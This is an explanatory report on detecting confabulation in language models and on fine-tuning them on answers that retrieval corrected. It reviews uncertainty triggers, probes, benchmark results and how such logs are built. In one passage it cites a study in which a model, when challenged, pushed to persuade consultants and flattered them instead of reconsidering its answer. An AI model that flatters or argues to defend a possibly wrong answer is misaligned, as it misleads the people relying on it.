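# Training language models on their own retrieval-corrected answers: methods, evidence and the risk of self-reinforcing errors

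## The idea: learning from answers that retrieval corrected

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. When a question calls for a fact that the model lacks, it often makes one up, such as a date, a name or a court case that sounds plausible and specific but is false. This is called confabulation. Many papers use the broader term hallucination, which also covers contradictions of a supplied document and failures of reasoning. A common remedy is to let the model search for documents and answer from them. Some confabulations come with a measurable sign of uncertainty inside the model, which a developer can use to trigger the search. A further proposal builds on this by recording each case in which a search corrected the answer, and later training the model on those records so that it confabulates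 less.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word confabulation more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They distinguish this from a model giving the same wrong answer every time because its training text contained a popular misconception. Measuring doubt by the disagreement between answers can catch the sotorasib error but has little chance of catching the misconception.

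### Why models confabulate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to how models first learn and partly to how developers grade them.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next word in a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog", but none can learn to label them with the pet's date of birth.

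The paper makes this precise by turning generation into a yes/no test. Take a list of which half are true statements and half are random plausible falsehoods, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of acceptable answers, and δ is the gap between the model's total probability for the statements above the cut-off and the true total. A birthday has two acceptable answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny, and ordinary next-word training pushes δ towards zero. If the model cannot separate the true date from the false ones at all, the misclassification rate is close to one half and the bound is close to 100%. As a rule of thumb for facts without any pattern, if 20%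 of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach the model to abstain, so confabulation is not inevitable in a finished assistant.

Grading encourages models to guess when a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for the newer model, which abstained on about half.

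Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models from the second half of 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They report each model's accuracy and a score equal to its right answers minus its wrong ones. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, which ranged from 28% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 47% for xAI's Grok 4. They then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers to between 9% and 20%. Accuracy also fell by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

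Web search reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a February 2026 test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, while GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% with search. Newer models may well do better. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a 4.2% rate for an unreleased Google model, but the report is second-hand and concerns a different test, so this figure can't be compared with the HalluHard results.

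### Retrieval, and three ways to change a model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents related to a question, and the model uses them to answer it. According to *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025), this lets the model use recent or specialised knowledge without frequent changes to its weights (the numbers that training sets), and lets readers trace answers to a source. The standard form searches once, before the model starts its answer. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that this often misses information the model needs partway through, which is why "dynamic" RAG searches during the answer. Both forms help only with the current answer, so the search has to run again if someone asks the same question later.

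Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The developer takes a trained model and a set of inputs, each paired with a target answer. Training then raises the probability of each word of the target, given the input and the words before it, whether or not the target is true. A model that can reproduce its targets may still do no better on other questions. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of training tends to make models memorise examples rather than learn rules that generalise.

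Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. A corrected answer and the confabulation it replaced form a natural pair. The result depends heavily on who marks the pairs and why. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, warns that when the truth is unwelcome, a model trained on human preferences may fabricate an answer in the style that people like.

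In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from a target text. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more likely, so the outcome depends on the rule. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives "I don't know" a separate reward. When this reward was moderate, it substantially reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in the larger models.

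### One question through the loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant in what year the lifeboat station at Ellersby, an invented village, closed. The model's first answer is 1962. Before the user sees it, the system draws four more answers to the same question, and they come out as 1958, 1971, 1962 and 1949. Only two of the five agree. The developer has set the trigger so that a search starts whenever fewer than four agree, and so it starts here. (Other systems read the signal from the probabilities of the words, or from a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations.)

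The search returns a page from a maritime museum stating that the last crew stood down in 1968. The model receives the question again with this page attached and answers 1968, and the user sees this answer. The system then logs the question, the first answer, the value of the signal (two out of five), the museum page and the corrected answer. Some weeks later, the developer fine-tunes the model on many thousands of such log entries.

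Nobody in this example has checked that 1968 is right. The answer is grounded, meaning that the retrieved page supports it, but the page may contain a mistake or describe a different station. The signal could also have triggered a search about a date the model already had right, which is a false alarm, or failed to trigger one when the model produced 1962 five times in a row, which is a missed confabulation.

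### Four lessons in one log entry

Before training on the log, the developer must decide what the model receives as input and what it should produce. The Ellersby entry allows at least four choices.

| Lesson | Input during training | Output that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the fact | The question alone | "1968" |
| Stay with supplied documents | The question and the museum page | "1968", as on the page, rather than "1962" |
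| Search or abstain | The question alone | A search request, or "I don't know" |
| Doubt and retract | The question and the first answer, "1962" | A withdrawal of "1962" |

The same question can be used to train a model to recall the answer or to abstain and search, but these goals conflict. A model that has learned to answer "1968" has no reason to search, and training it to search doesn't teach it the date. Learning the date helps with only one question, while learning to search might generalize to other obscure local dates. It might also generalize too far, so that the model searches for answers it could recall, such as the capital of France.

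Recalled answers can also be out of date, because facts change. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report of October 2026, describes a test in which the fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers were usually right, but on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Training on corrected answers would store the current version of such a fact in the weights, and replacing it would take another round of training.

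A model may need to learn to stay with retrieved documents, even when it has the museum page in front of it. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tracked a model's internal states as it worked with relevant, distracting and random documents. It found that the later layers increasingly favour what the model already holds in its weights, which limits the influence of the retrieved text. The HalluHard results are consistent with this. On research questions, The Decoder reports, web search cut the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 cited nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. Its rate of claims that the cited source does not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, which is still high.

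Without help, models do not reliably retract an answer they have already written. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed to be wrong. The harder they pushed, the more the model tried to persuade them, including through flattery. The Ellersby case is very different because the doubt comes from inside the system, but the study suggests that learning to recall or search would not also teach a model to retract.

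### Why train when the search already worked

The simplest reasons are money and time, since every search adds a delay and needs an index and a search service that somebody has to maintain. In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) moved retrieval into the model. They trained a separate block of weights on a collection of documents, used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write out the relevant passage from memory before answering, and improved this with reinforcement learning. In their own tests, the model was as accurate as strong RAG systems and 3 to 19 times faster. Such a model can also work on a device without a connection or inside a closed network.

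*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested EntiGraph, a method that generates synthetic text from a small collection of documents and continues pretraining on it. This training alone gave more than 80% of the improvement that RAG gave, with no access to the documents at answering time. It still helped when the model could also retrieve, so a developer can combine the two. The RING and EntiGraph results both suggest that training can improve recall, but neither comes from training on corrected mistakes. Both methods train on whole collections, while a log of corrections holds scattered single facts that the model got wrong.

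The more interesting reason for this training is that it might reduce the confabulations that never trigger a search. *From Memorization to Absorption* notes that retrieval depends on the model recognising that it needs outside knowledge, and that this often fails when partial knowledge is enough for a confident wrong answer. Better retrieval cannot help when no search starts. These confabulations are also missing from the log, which contains only episodes that triggered a search. Training can therefore reduce them only if what the model learns from the errors that the signal caught carries over to those it missed. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between the four lessons. The reasons also differ in their effect on running costs, because recall saves searches, whereas a model that has learned to search more often costs more to run.

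### What exists so far

Researchers have built most of the parts. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups many earlier methods into one framework, in which a model evaluates its own outputs and the resulting signal is used to improve either the answer or the model. The framework leaves out retrieval. Dynamic RAG adds searches while the model is answering, and "parametric" RAG, the other subject of the 2025 tutorial, puts retrieved knowledge into the weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a procedure close to the Ellersby example but without the search. The model is asked the same question in several wordings, and if it doesn't reliably give the correct answer, it is fine-tuned to say "I don't know". Some systems combine several parts. AutoRAG-LoRA connects a hallucination detector to the training of small added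 weights, and reinforcement learning from feature rewards turns readings of the model's activations into a reward.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole loop on the logs of a deployed assistant. Such a test would also be harder to score, because logs lack the known answers that come with SimpleQA and the questions behind RING, which let a researcher count errors before and after training. The log entry for Ellersby, for example, has only a museum page to check against.

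## How an internal signal triggers retrieval, and how often it is wrong

The assistant in the Ellersby example searched because only two of its five answers agreed. Developers can use several other signals. The choice affects not only the answer the user sees but also training, because every false alarm logs a question the model could already answer.

### What the system computes

The cheapest signals use numbers that the model produces anyway. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. FLARE, a method from 2023, searches when the probability of a token falls below a threshold, and then rewrites the passage with the retrieved documents. Other methods use the entropy of all the probabilities at that step:

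H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

If the model gives one year a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy H is about 0.13. If it gives four years 0.25 each, H is about 1.39. DRAGIN, a method from 2024, combines entropy with attention, a measure of how strongly later tokens draw on a given token, and skips words such as "the". Doubt about a name that the rest of the sentence depends on therefore counts for more than doubt about a connecting word. When the combined score passes a threshold, DRAGIN builds a search query from the words with the most attention. Computing the score takes almost no extra work, but the model has to resume writing after each search. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) reports four to six model calls per question.

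Token entropy can be high even when a model consistently gives the same fact, because the fact can be worded in different ways. Comparing whole answers avoids much of this problem. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The five Ellersby answers (1962 twice and three other years once each) have a semantic entropy of 1.33, on a scale from 0 if all five agree to 1.61 if all five differ.

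Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, compare answers across languages. Their system, Rowen, has the model rephrase the question in k ways (they used six), answer each version in English, translate each version into Chinese and answer it again. The model then judges whether each English answer matches its Chinese partner, which gives a consistency score:

Z = (1/k) × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ)

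Each C is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the system searches when Z falls below a threshold. Suppose the six pairs for Ellersby are 1962/1962, 1962/1958, 1971/1949, 1958/1958, 1962/1971 and 1949/1962. Two of them match, so Z is 2/6, or 0.33, and the system searches if the threshold is 0.5. For the capital of France, Z would be 1 and the model would answer directly. But Z would also be 1 if the model gave the same wrong year all twelve times. Ding and colleagues chose two languages because samples in a single language often agree on a wrong answer, and a further version of Rowen adds a comparison with a second model. These comparisons help only when the other language or model doesn't produce the same mistake.

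Rowen makes many model calls per question, though the exact number is unclear. Ding and colleagues report four to eight, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted between 29 and 80 on other datasets. Six questions in two languages already require twelve answers, so the lower figure presumably groups several answers into one call.

Another way to avoid differences in wording is to compare the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The method in *SEAKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) draws 20 continuations of the same prompt and takes the middle layer's activations at the final token of each. It puts the dot products of every pair of lists in a table called a Gram matrix, makes a small adjustment, and takes the determinant. The determinant grows as the lists, treated as vectors, point in more different directions. For two vectors of length one, ignoring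 the adjustment, it is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The method searches when the result exceeds a threshold that Yao and colleagues tuned on a sample of questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted 10 to 15 model calls per question for this method.

Classifiers need labelled examples in advance but no repeated samples. *DioR* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains two. The first runs before the model answers. It estimates how much each word of the question influences the model, and treats evenly spread influence as a sign that the model has not picked out the key words. The second checks tokens as the model writes them. Both use a cut-off of 0.5 to trigger a search. To label training data for the second classifier, Guo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, continue shortened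 Wikipedia articles. They marked a continuation as hallucinated when its names and dates did not match the original. These labels are rough, because a continuation can contain a true fact that the article leaves out.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes directly on activations. Their simplest probe computes

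p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations for a token at a late layer, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. This takes one short calculation per token, so the system can flag a name while the model is still writing. A stronger version also trains small additional weights inside the model (LoRA adapters), which can change how the model writes unless the developer limits the change.

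### How well the signals detect false claims

To train a probe, Obeso and colleagues needed many examples of true and false details. They asked models for long answers full of specifics about scientific topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 84% of 50 cases. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

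This matters for the training loop because a system that corrects answers by searching would make similar mistakes. A search may find nothing about a true but obscure fact, such as the year a village lifeboat station closed, and here a fact that can't be found counts as a hallucination.

The main measure in this study is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false detail gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the stronger probe reached 0.90 and the simple one 0.87, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, which Obeso and colleagues had to adapt to answers with many separate claims. On short trivia questions, semantic entropy reached 0.81, against 0.98 for the stronger probe. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain token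 entropy beat the simple probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. Probes therefore have their clearest advantage on long answers, but they need long answers in their training data, since those trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

A developer can't tell from a high AUC where to set the threshold. That choice depends on recall, the share of false claims on which the trigger fires, and precision, the share of firings that are on false claims. With the threshold set so that 10% of true details were wrongly flagged, the stronger probe caught 72% of false details on Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%.

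Precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. If 200 of 1,000 details were false, the stronger probe would catch 144 of them and raise 80 false alarms, so 64% of its triggers would be justified. If only 50 were false, it would catch 36 and raise 95 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 27% even though its detection and false-alarm rates were unchanged. A developer who reduces confabulation can therefore expect a growing share of the remaining triggers to be false alarms, unless the threshold or the probe changes.

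Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough for production. In one test, the model stopped and abstained whenever a token's score passed the threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers. A search trigger can tolerate more false alarms than this, because a false alarm only adds a search and the user still gets an answer. The probes also target invented names, dates and citations, so they may miss a false relation between two real things, such as a real film credited to a real director who did not make it.

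Rowen has weaker detection results. Ding and colleagues report that the full version of Rowen classified 59% of cases correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 73% on StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that need several steps. The model was the older gpt-3.5-turbo, whose answers scored as truthful about 48% of the time on TruthfulQA. Flagging every answer would have been right about 52% of the time, so 59% is a small improvement. This may be because many misconceptions are shared across languages.

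### Whether better triggers give better answers

Papers that introduce a trigger often also change the search query and how the documents are used, so it is hard to tell what the trigger contributed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods using the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same search engine over Wikipedia, with 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows three of the datasets: Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries; TriviaQA; and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

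| Trigger | Natural Questions: correct / searches per question | TriviaQA: correct / searches per question | 2WikiMultihopQA: correct / searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% / 0 | 63.6% / 0 | 31.8% / 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% / 1 | 61.0% / 1 | 37.4% / 1 |
| FLARE | 45.0% / 2.07 | 64.8% / 1.39 | 42.4% / 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% / 2.24 | 66.6% / 2.06 | 45.6% / 2.92 |
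| Rowen, full version | 49.4% / 7.27 | 65.6% / 6.93 | 44.4% / 7.85 |
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 50.6% / 0.73 | 65.0% / 0.22 | 37.6% / 0.95 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 51.2% / 0.58 | 64.6% / 0.22 | 37.6% / 0.97 |

On TriviaQA, always searching made the answers worse, while a simple entropy rule searched on about one question in five and beat both always searching and never searching. On Natural Questions, the simple rules matched or beat the elaborate methods with far fewer searches. However, the differences between the best methods are small, and one percentage point is only five questions. The 1.6 model calls reported for the similarity rule on Natural Questions are also probably too low. That figure is almost exactly one call plus the 0.58 searches, so it seems to leave out the additional samples the rule needs.

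On 2WikiMultihopQA, by contrast, the simple rules trigger a search on nearly every question, so they perform much like a system that always searches once. DRAGIN does better, but it searches about three times per question, which suits questions that need several facts.

DRAGIN's high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that its signal is good. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the signals separately by checking whether each method could distinguish questions the model answers correctly on its own from those it gets wrong. Most of the elaborate methods, including DRAGIN, did little better than chance. SeaKR did well at this on questions that need a single fact, but its answer accuracy on Natural Questions was 40.6%, lower than with no search. In their own tests, Yao and colleagues found that the way SeaKR selects and uses documents contributed more to its results than its trigger did.

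*DioR* includes a cleaner test of a trigger, in which Guo and colleagues replaced their second classifier with a rule that searches whenever a token's probability falls below 0.5. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 27.4% to 22.3% on HotpotQA, another dataset of questions that need several facts, and from 26.6% to 23.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA. On StrategyQA the score fell by only 1.3 points, and the model did as well without any search as with the full system. So a trained classifier can improve on a fixed probability threshold, at least for a small model from 2023.

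Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) also got good results from selective search in a short July paper, *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*. They used semantic entropy to decide when Llama-2-7B should search on Natural Questions, and report gains of 5.9% over never searching and 3.3% over always searching. With a signal based on token entropy, the gains were 4.7% and 2.1%. They don't report how many searches this method avoided, and Llama-2-7B is again an old model.

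### Harmless doubt and confident errors

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *QuCo-RAG* that a model's internal signals are the wrong basis for triggering retrieval. In their opening example, DRAGIN raised a false alarm and missed a confabulation in the same answer. It assigned high uncertainty to "Il", a token that already appeared in the question, and low uncertainty to "Mario Camerini", whom the model had wrongly named as the director.

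These false alarms occur because entropy measures how many continuations are plausible, and several may be plausible even when no fact is in doubt. For example, the model could begin a sentence in two different ways, or give either a film's original title or its translation. Filtering out common words removes some of these cases, but it evidently did not remove "Il".

Confident confabulations are harder to detect. Token entropy, semantic entropy and SeaKR's determinant all measure how widely the model's predictions spread, so they are low when one wrong answer dominates. Common misconceptions are a familiar cause, but a question can also strongly suggest a particular wrong answer. Min and colleagues say that later training often makes the problem worse by encouraging models to answer decisively.

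An early mistake can also mislead the search that follows. Min and colleagues asked who the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War* is. The model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, with low uncertainty, then made up a mother called Natalia Maslennikova. DRAGIN triggered a search only at "Natalia", using the query "Igor Maslennikov mother". The search returned nothing useful about the film's real director, Xawery Żuławski, and the false answer went uncorrected. A log would show a search following high uncertainty, as intended, even though the query already contained the error.

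A probe has a better chance of catching confident errors because it is trained on claims labeled true or false and doesn't depend on spread alone. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model detected false details in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC. This suggests that probes detect signs that a claim is false, beyond the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. But the results pool uncertain and confident errors, so they don't show how many confident errors a probe would catch.

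Min and colleagues' alternative, QuCo-RAG, uses the pretraining text to decide when to search. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in that text, and searches if the average is below 1,000. After each sentence, a small additional model extracts its claims as pairs of names with a relation between them, such as a film and a person linked by "directed by". If the two names never occur within the same 1,000-token stretch of the pretraining text, the system searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence. The query contains the first name and the relation but leaves out the second name. In the *Polish-Russian War* example, the system searched before the model answered because the film's title was rare, and found the director, Żuławski. The second check then rejected the name the model had invented for his mother, and another search found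 the correct one, Małgorzata Braunek.

With OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose training text is public, QuCo-RAG got 32.7% of answers exactly right on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 22.8% for DRAGIN and 25.3% for SeaKR. But it also searched about twice as often as either, 2.61 times per question. A version that uses only the count made before the answer allows a fairer comparison. It reached 27.6% with 0.76 searches per question, while searching once for every question gave 23.7%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, DRAGIN searched 1.69 times per question and reached 55.2%, no better than the model without search. QuCo-RAG reached 66.4% with 0.93 searches. Badly timed searches or poor queries seem a more likely explanation for DRAGIN's result than too little retrieval, which Min and colleagues blame, because DRAGIN searched more often than QuCo-RAG.

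Two names can occur together in the training text for reasons unrelated to the claim, so a positive count proves little. A true claim can trigger a false alarm if the model writes "NYC" where the training text has "New York City", and the counts don't cover events after the text was collected. Developers of closed models can count in their own training data, but outsiders have to substitute other text, which seems to work reasonably well. With counts from OLMo-2's training text, GPT-5-chat answered 59.7% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, compared with 51.0% after a single search.

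### Uncertainty, falsehood and the value of a search

Ideally, a trigger would fire when a search would improve the answer. The signals above instead estimate whether the model is uncertain or whether a claim is false. Uncertainty and false claims often occur together, but the model in the "Il" example was uncertain without making a false claim, and the invented director was a false claim made with little uncertainty.

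Searching can also fail to help when the model is uncertain and wrong. MuSiQue, another dataset in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, has questions that require chaining several facts. The model answered 10.6% of them correctly without searching and 10.0% with one search per question. The simple uncertainty rules triggered a search for practically every question, and the model's answers without searching were indeed wrong about nine times in ten. Methods that searched several times answered only about 14% correctly.

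In other cases retrieval does harm. *URAG* (2026) compared several retrieval methods on Llama-3.1-8B. On one programming test the model scored 88% without retrieval, between 83% and 86% with most of the methods, and 28% with one. On another, retrieval raised the score from 21% to as much as 82%. A developer cannot tell from a signal that measures only the model's doubt whether retrieval will help or harm, because the result also depends on the documents and on how the model uses them.

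Dey and colleagues propose to distinguish two reasons a model may be uncertain. It may have seen almost nothing about the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, and so need to search. For Chelsea, it may have seen the names of several successive coaches, and they suggest that more reasoning could help it choose between them. They want to train one probe to estimate how often a fact occurs in the training text and another to estimate how many conflicting versions of it appear there. They have not yet tested these probes, and the gains they report come from existing uncertainty measures. The Chelsea example is also debatable, since reasoning cannot reveal a coach appointed after the training data ends.

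A more direct approach would be to train the trigger on whether searching improved the answer. This requires answering every question both with and without a search and comparing both answers with a known correct one. An ordinary log lacks the correct answers, as well as answers produced with a search for questions where the trigger didn't start one.

Measuring the signal again after the search doesn't solve the problem either, because retrieval changes its meaning. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) finds that token uncertainty is a good indicator of unsupported facts in controlled tests where researchers altered details of an answer. But what it indicates depends on whether the documents cover the question. If they don't, the model may answer from memory, and its confidence has little to do with the documents. Agreement between samples has a similar limit. *When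 Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) describes retrieval failures that can't be detected from uncertainty in the answers alone. With the museum page attached, the Ellersby assistant would probably answer 1968 five times out of five, even if the page described a different station.

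## From a triggered search to a training record

A developer could fine-tune a model on log entries like the one for the Ellersby lifeboat station, but could not tell from them why some are wrong. For example, the search may have missed the right page, or the model may have opened a different one.

### What an entry should hold

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) recommends recording the search queries, the ranked list of documents, the document versions the model opened, the exact passages it received, the reason it stopped and the final answer. The table applies this list to Ellersby and adds what training and later checks need.

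| Field | Ellersby entry | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with any rewritten version | The user's question about the closing year | Training on the input the model actually receives; finding errors in the rewriting |
| First answer and the other samples | 1962; then 1958, 1971, 1962 and 1949 | Pairing the correction with the error it replaced; training the model to retract |
| Signal value and threshold | Two of five agree; search if fewer than four do | Measuring false alarms; trying other thresholds |
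| Search query, ranked results and pages opened | The query, ten results, the museum page | Distinguishing a page the search missed from one the model did not open |
| Exact passage, with the page's version and date | The sentence about the last crew | Training the model to stay with documents; removing the entry if the page turns out to be wrong |
| Final answer and reason for stopping | 1968; the model finished normally | Separating wrong answers from abstentions and unfinished searches |
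| Versions of the model and the search system | Those in use that day | Knowing whether the entry still describes the current system |
| Result of any later check | Empty | Measuring how accurate the log is |

Storing the signal value for answers that did not trigger a search is also useful. It adds little overhead and lets the developer work out how often a different threshold would have triggered one.

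### Why a correction needs outside evidence

A system could use fewer resources by skipping the search and asking the model to review its own answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey of such methods by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone works for general tasks. Some earlier successes came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when the model should revise, which prevented it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Other experiments began with a poor prompt, which made the first answers easy to improve.

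The survey found that models revise well when they get reliable feedback, such as the results of running code or searching documents, but are bad at producing that feedback themselves. The exceptions are tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately. The Ellersby question is not such a task, because a model that does not know the closing year has nothing to check 1962 against.

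Pagadala and colleagues' results with newer models support the same conclusion. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions that require combining several documents, and selected those that each of four open models got wrong without documents. They then asked again, with the model's own wrong answer already in the conversation as a confident statement. The models repeated the error in 95% of their definite answers without documents, and in 82% with passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. Accuracy was 83 percentage points higher with passages that contained the answer than with the on-topic passages that lacked it. Nobody told the models to look for a mistake, so this is not a direct test of self-review, but it shows that additional text helps little unless it contains the answer.

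Kamoi and colleagues also warn that if a system searches only to correct its first answer, an improvement shows that searching helps. But the same search might have helped as much before the first answer. The fair comparison is with a system that always searches, as in the tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues.

### How the search goes wrong

Pagadala and colleagues also let two of the models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, run their own searches on about 25 questions. The page with the answer appeared in the results in 44% of Qwen3.5's attempts and in 31% to 42% of Nemotron's, depending on whether the conversation contained the earlier error. Qwen3.5 opened a page with the decisive passage in 24% to 32% of its attempts, and Nemotron did so in 8% to 19%. Even when the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results, each model opened a page with the decisive passage in fewer than half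 of its attempts.

Returning more results per search did not solve the problem. In a larger test with 100 questions, going from five to 20 results raised the share of the right documents found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by an estimated half a point, with a margin of error of more than five points either way. These questions are much harder than the one about Ellersby, so simple lookups should succeed more often.

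When the right passage is missing, the answer is usually wrong. *RAGFlip* (2026) studied the effects of replacing a keyword search system with a newer one. On HotpotQA, the three replacements it tested sometimes missed a passage that the old system had found. The model had answered correctly with the old system in 79 of these cases, and after the switch it answered 76 of those 79 incorrectly.

A page that nearly answers the question can be worse than one that doesn't address it. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that name only the broader category of the answer with pages that don't mention the answer at all. For Ellersby, a category page might state that several stations on that coast closed in the 1960s. With the category pages, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered wrongly 16 to 20 percentage points more often and declined to answer much less often. Part of the gap comes from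 the questions, because the models also did worse on the ones paired with category pages when they were given no page.

Search results can also contradict each other, as when one page gives 1968 and another 1971. A search system that ranks pages by similarity to the question may return five copies of the first claim, which makes it look well supported. *Entropic Claim Resolution* (Di Gioia, 2026) proposes checking the claims that best separate the candidate answers. The system assigns each answer a probability and updates it after every check. It stops when the checked claims do not contradict each other and the entropy is at most 0.3 bits, which for two candidates means that one has a probability of at least about 95%. If it never meets both conditions, it presents the competing answers. A developer could use the same rule to keep unresolved conflicts out of the training data.

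The formula that Di Gioia's system uses to choose claims seems to work against this aim, however:

score = |p₊ − p₋| / (p₊ + p₋) × H × confidence

Here p₊ is the total probability of the candidates that cite the claim, p₋ is the total probability of the rest, and H is the current entropy. A claim that every candidate cites gets the highest score, even though checking it cannot help choose between them. A claim that supports only one of two equally likely years gets zero. Di Gioia also adds a bonus for claims that directly contradict one already checked. Di Gioia defends the formula as a way to settle on an answer quickly, but correctness matters more than speed in a log.

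A model given the right passage can still misread it or repeat its earlier error. When Pagadala and colleagues gave four models the passages but kept each model's old wrong answer in the conversation, three models answered 93% to 95% of questions correctly. The fourth, Nemotron, answered only 57% correctly, compared with 73% when the old answer was absent. The Ellersby system avoids this risk by leaving 1962 out of the second prompt. A system that searches midway through an answer usually keeps the sentences it has already written, including any mistakes. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SoK* that models often overlook relevant text in the middle of long inputs.

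Some searches end without an answer. When the researchers gave the two searching models the decisive passage at the start, Qwen3.5 answered 44 of 50 questions correctly and Nemotron 21 of 52. In 19 cases, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned nothing. Unless the log records why each search stopped, these cases would look like failures to find or understand the passage.

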